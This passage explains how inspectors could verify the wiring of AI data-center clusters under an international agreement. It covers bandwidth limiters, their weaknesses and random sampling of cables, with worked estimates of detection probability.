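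Training needs far more bandwidth than generating text. By Cankaya's estimate, 256 H100s that generate text at full capacity send less than 1 Gbit/s, so a limit of 1 Gbit/s would be more than enough for 128. A model with 100 billion parameters has about 200 gigabytes of gradients at two bytes each. Sending them once at 1 Gbit/s takes about 27 minutes, so 100,000 training steps would take five years.

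Bandwidth limiters between groups of chips let a verifier check topology without knowing the wiring inside each group. They also give positive evidence that two groups are separate, which link records can't do unless the set is complete. If every cable between two halls of 60,000 H100s passes through a limiter set well below 300 Gbit/s, the halls stay separate under the 2024 US proposal's definition, whatever the operator's switches report.

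The limit fails if the operator has one unlimited cable that the verifier doesn't know about. It also depends on training continuing to need frequent exchanges. If a new method exchanged results only once every 500 steps, the five years in the illustration would shrink to less than four days. The report treats progress in distributed training as a core difficulty for verification. Larger racks also weaken the limit, since an NVL576 might not need other racks. An honest owner who wants to train across many groups can't accept the limit, so it suits clusters that only serve finished models.

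### Following the cables

Physical inspection has the least in common with the switches' own records, because an inspector who follows a cable by hand doesn't rely on anyone's chips, code or keys. An inspector can also find a switch that has no cable to a declared device, which link records, taps and port accounts would all miss. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that inspectors with access could immediately start visiting data centers, counting chips and installing cameras.

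Checking every cable in a large cluster would take a long time, but a random sample may be enough. If a fraction p of the items is wrong and the inspector checks n of them, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

In the two-tier cluster with 100,000 NICs, the spines have about 100,000 ports in use. If the operator adds a hidden leaf with 256 NICs and 256 cables to the spines, an inspector who follows the cables from about 1,200 randomly chosen spine ports has a 95% chance of finding one that leads to it. If the leaf has only 8 NICs and 8 cables, the inspector has to check about 31,000 ports for the same chance, though 8 extra accelerators hardly matter in a cluster of that size.

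If a shuffle box or a crowded cable tray hides a fiber's path, the inspector can briefly unplug the cable and see which link disappears from the controller's map. If the wrong link disappears, or none does, the map is false. Spectrum-X recovers from a cut link in milliseconds, so an operator might tolerate a few such tests during a training run.

Inspectors can check the cabling only on the day they visit, and the operator can move cables the next day. Cankaya therefore wants continuous monitoring of who enters the data center, which devices they touch and how the verifier's taps are wired, with random inspections of other components. Even then, Cankaya would not trust a processor made outside the inspector's country on the basis of an examination alone. An inspector can see that a cable goes into a switch but not what the switch's chip does with the traffic.

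Physical inspection also supports the other two methods. A fiber hidden in a wall could bypass both the taps and the bandwidth limiter, so for that threat they count as one witness. Switch records have a different weakness, which is that they depend on the operator's administration, but they continue between visits. Inspectors can also use a controller's history to help choose which cables to follow next time.
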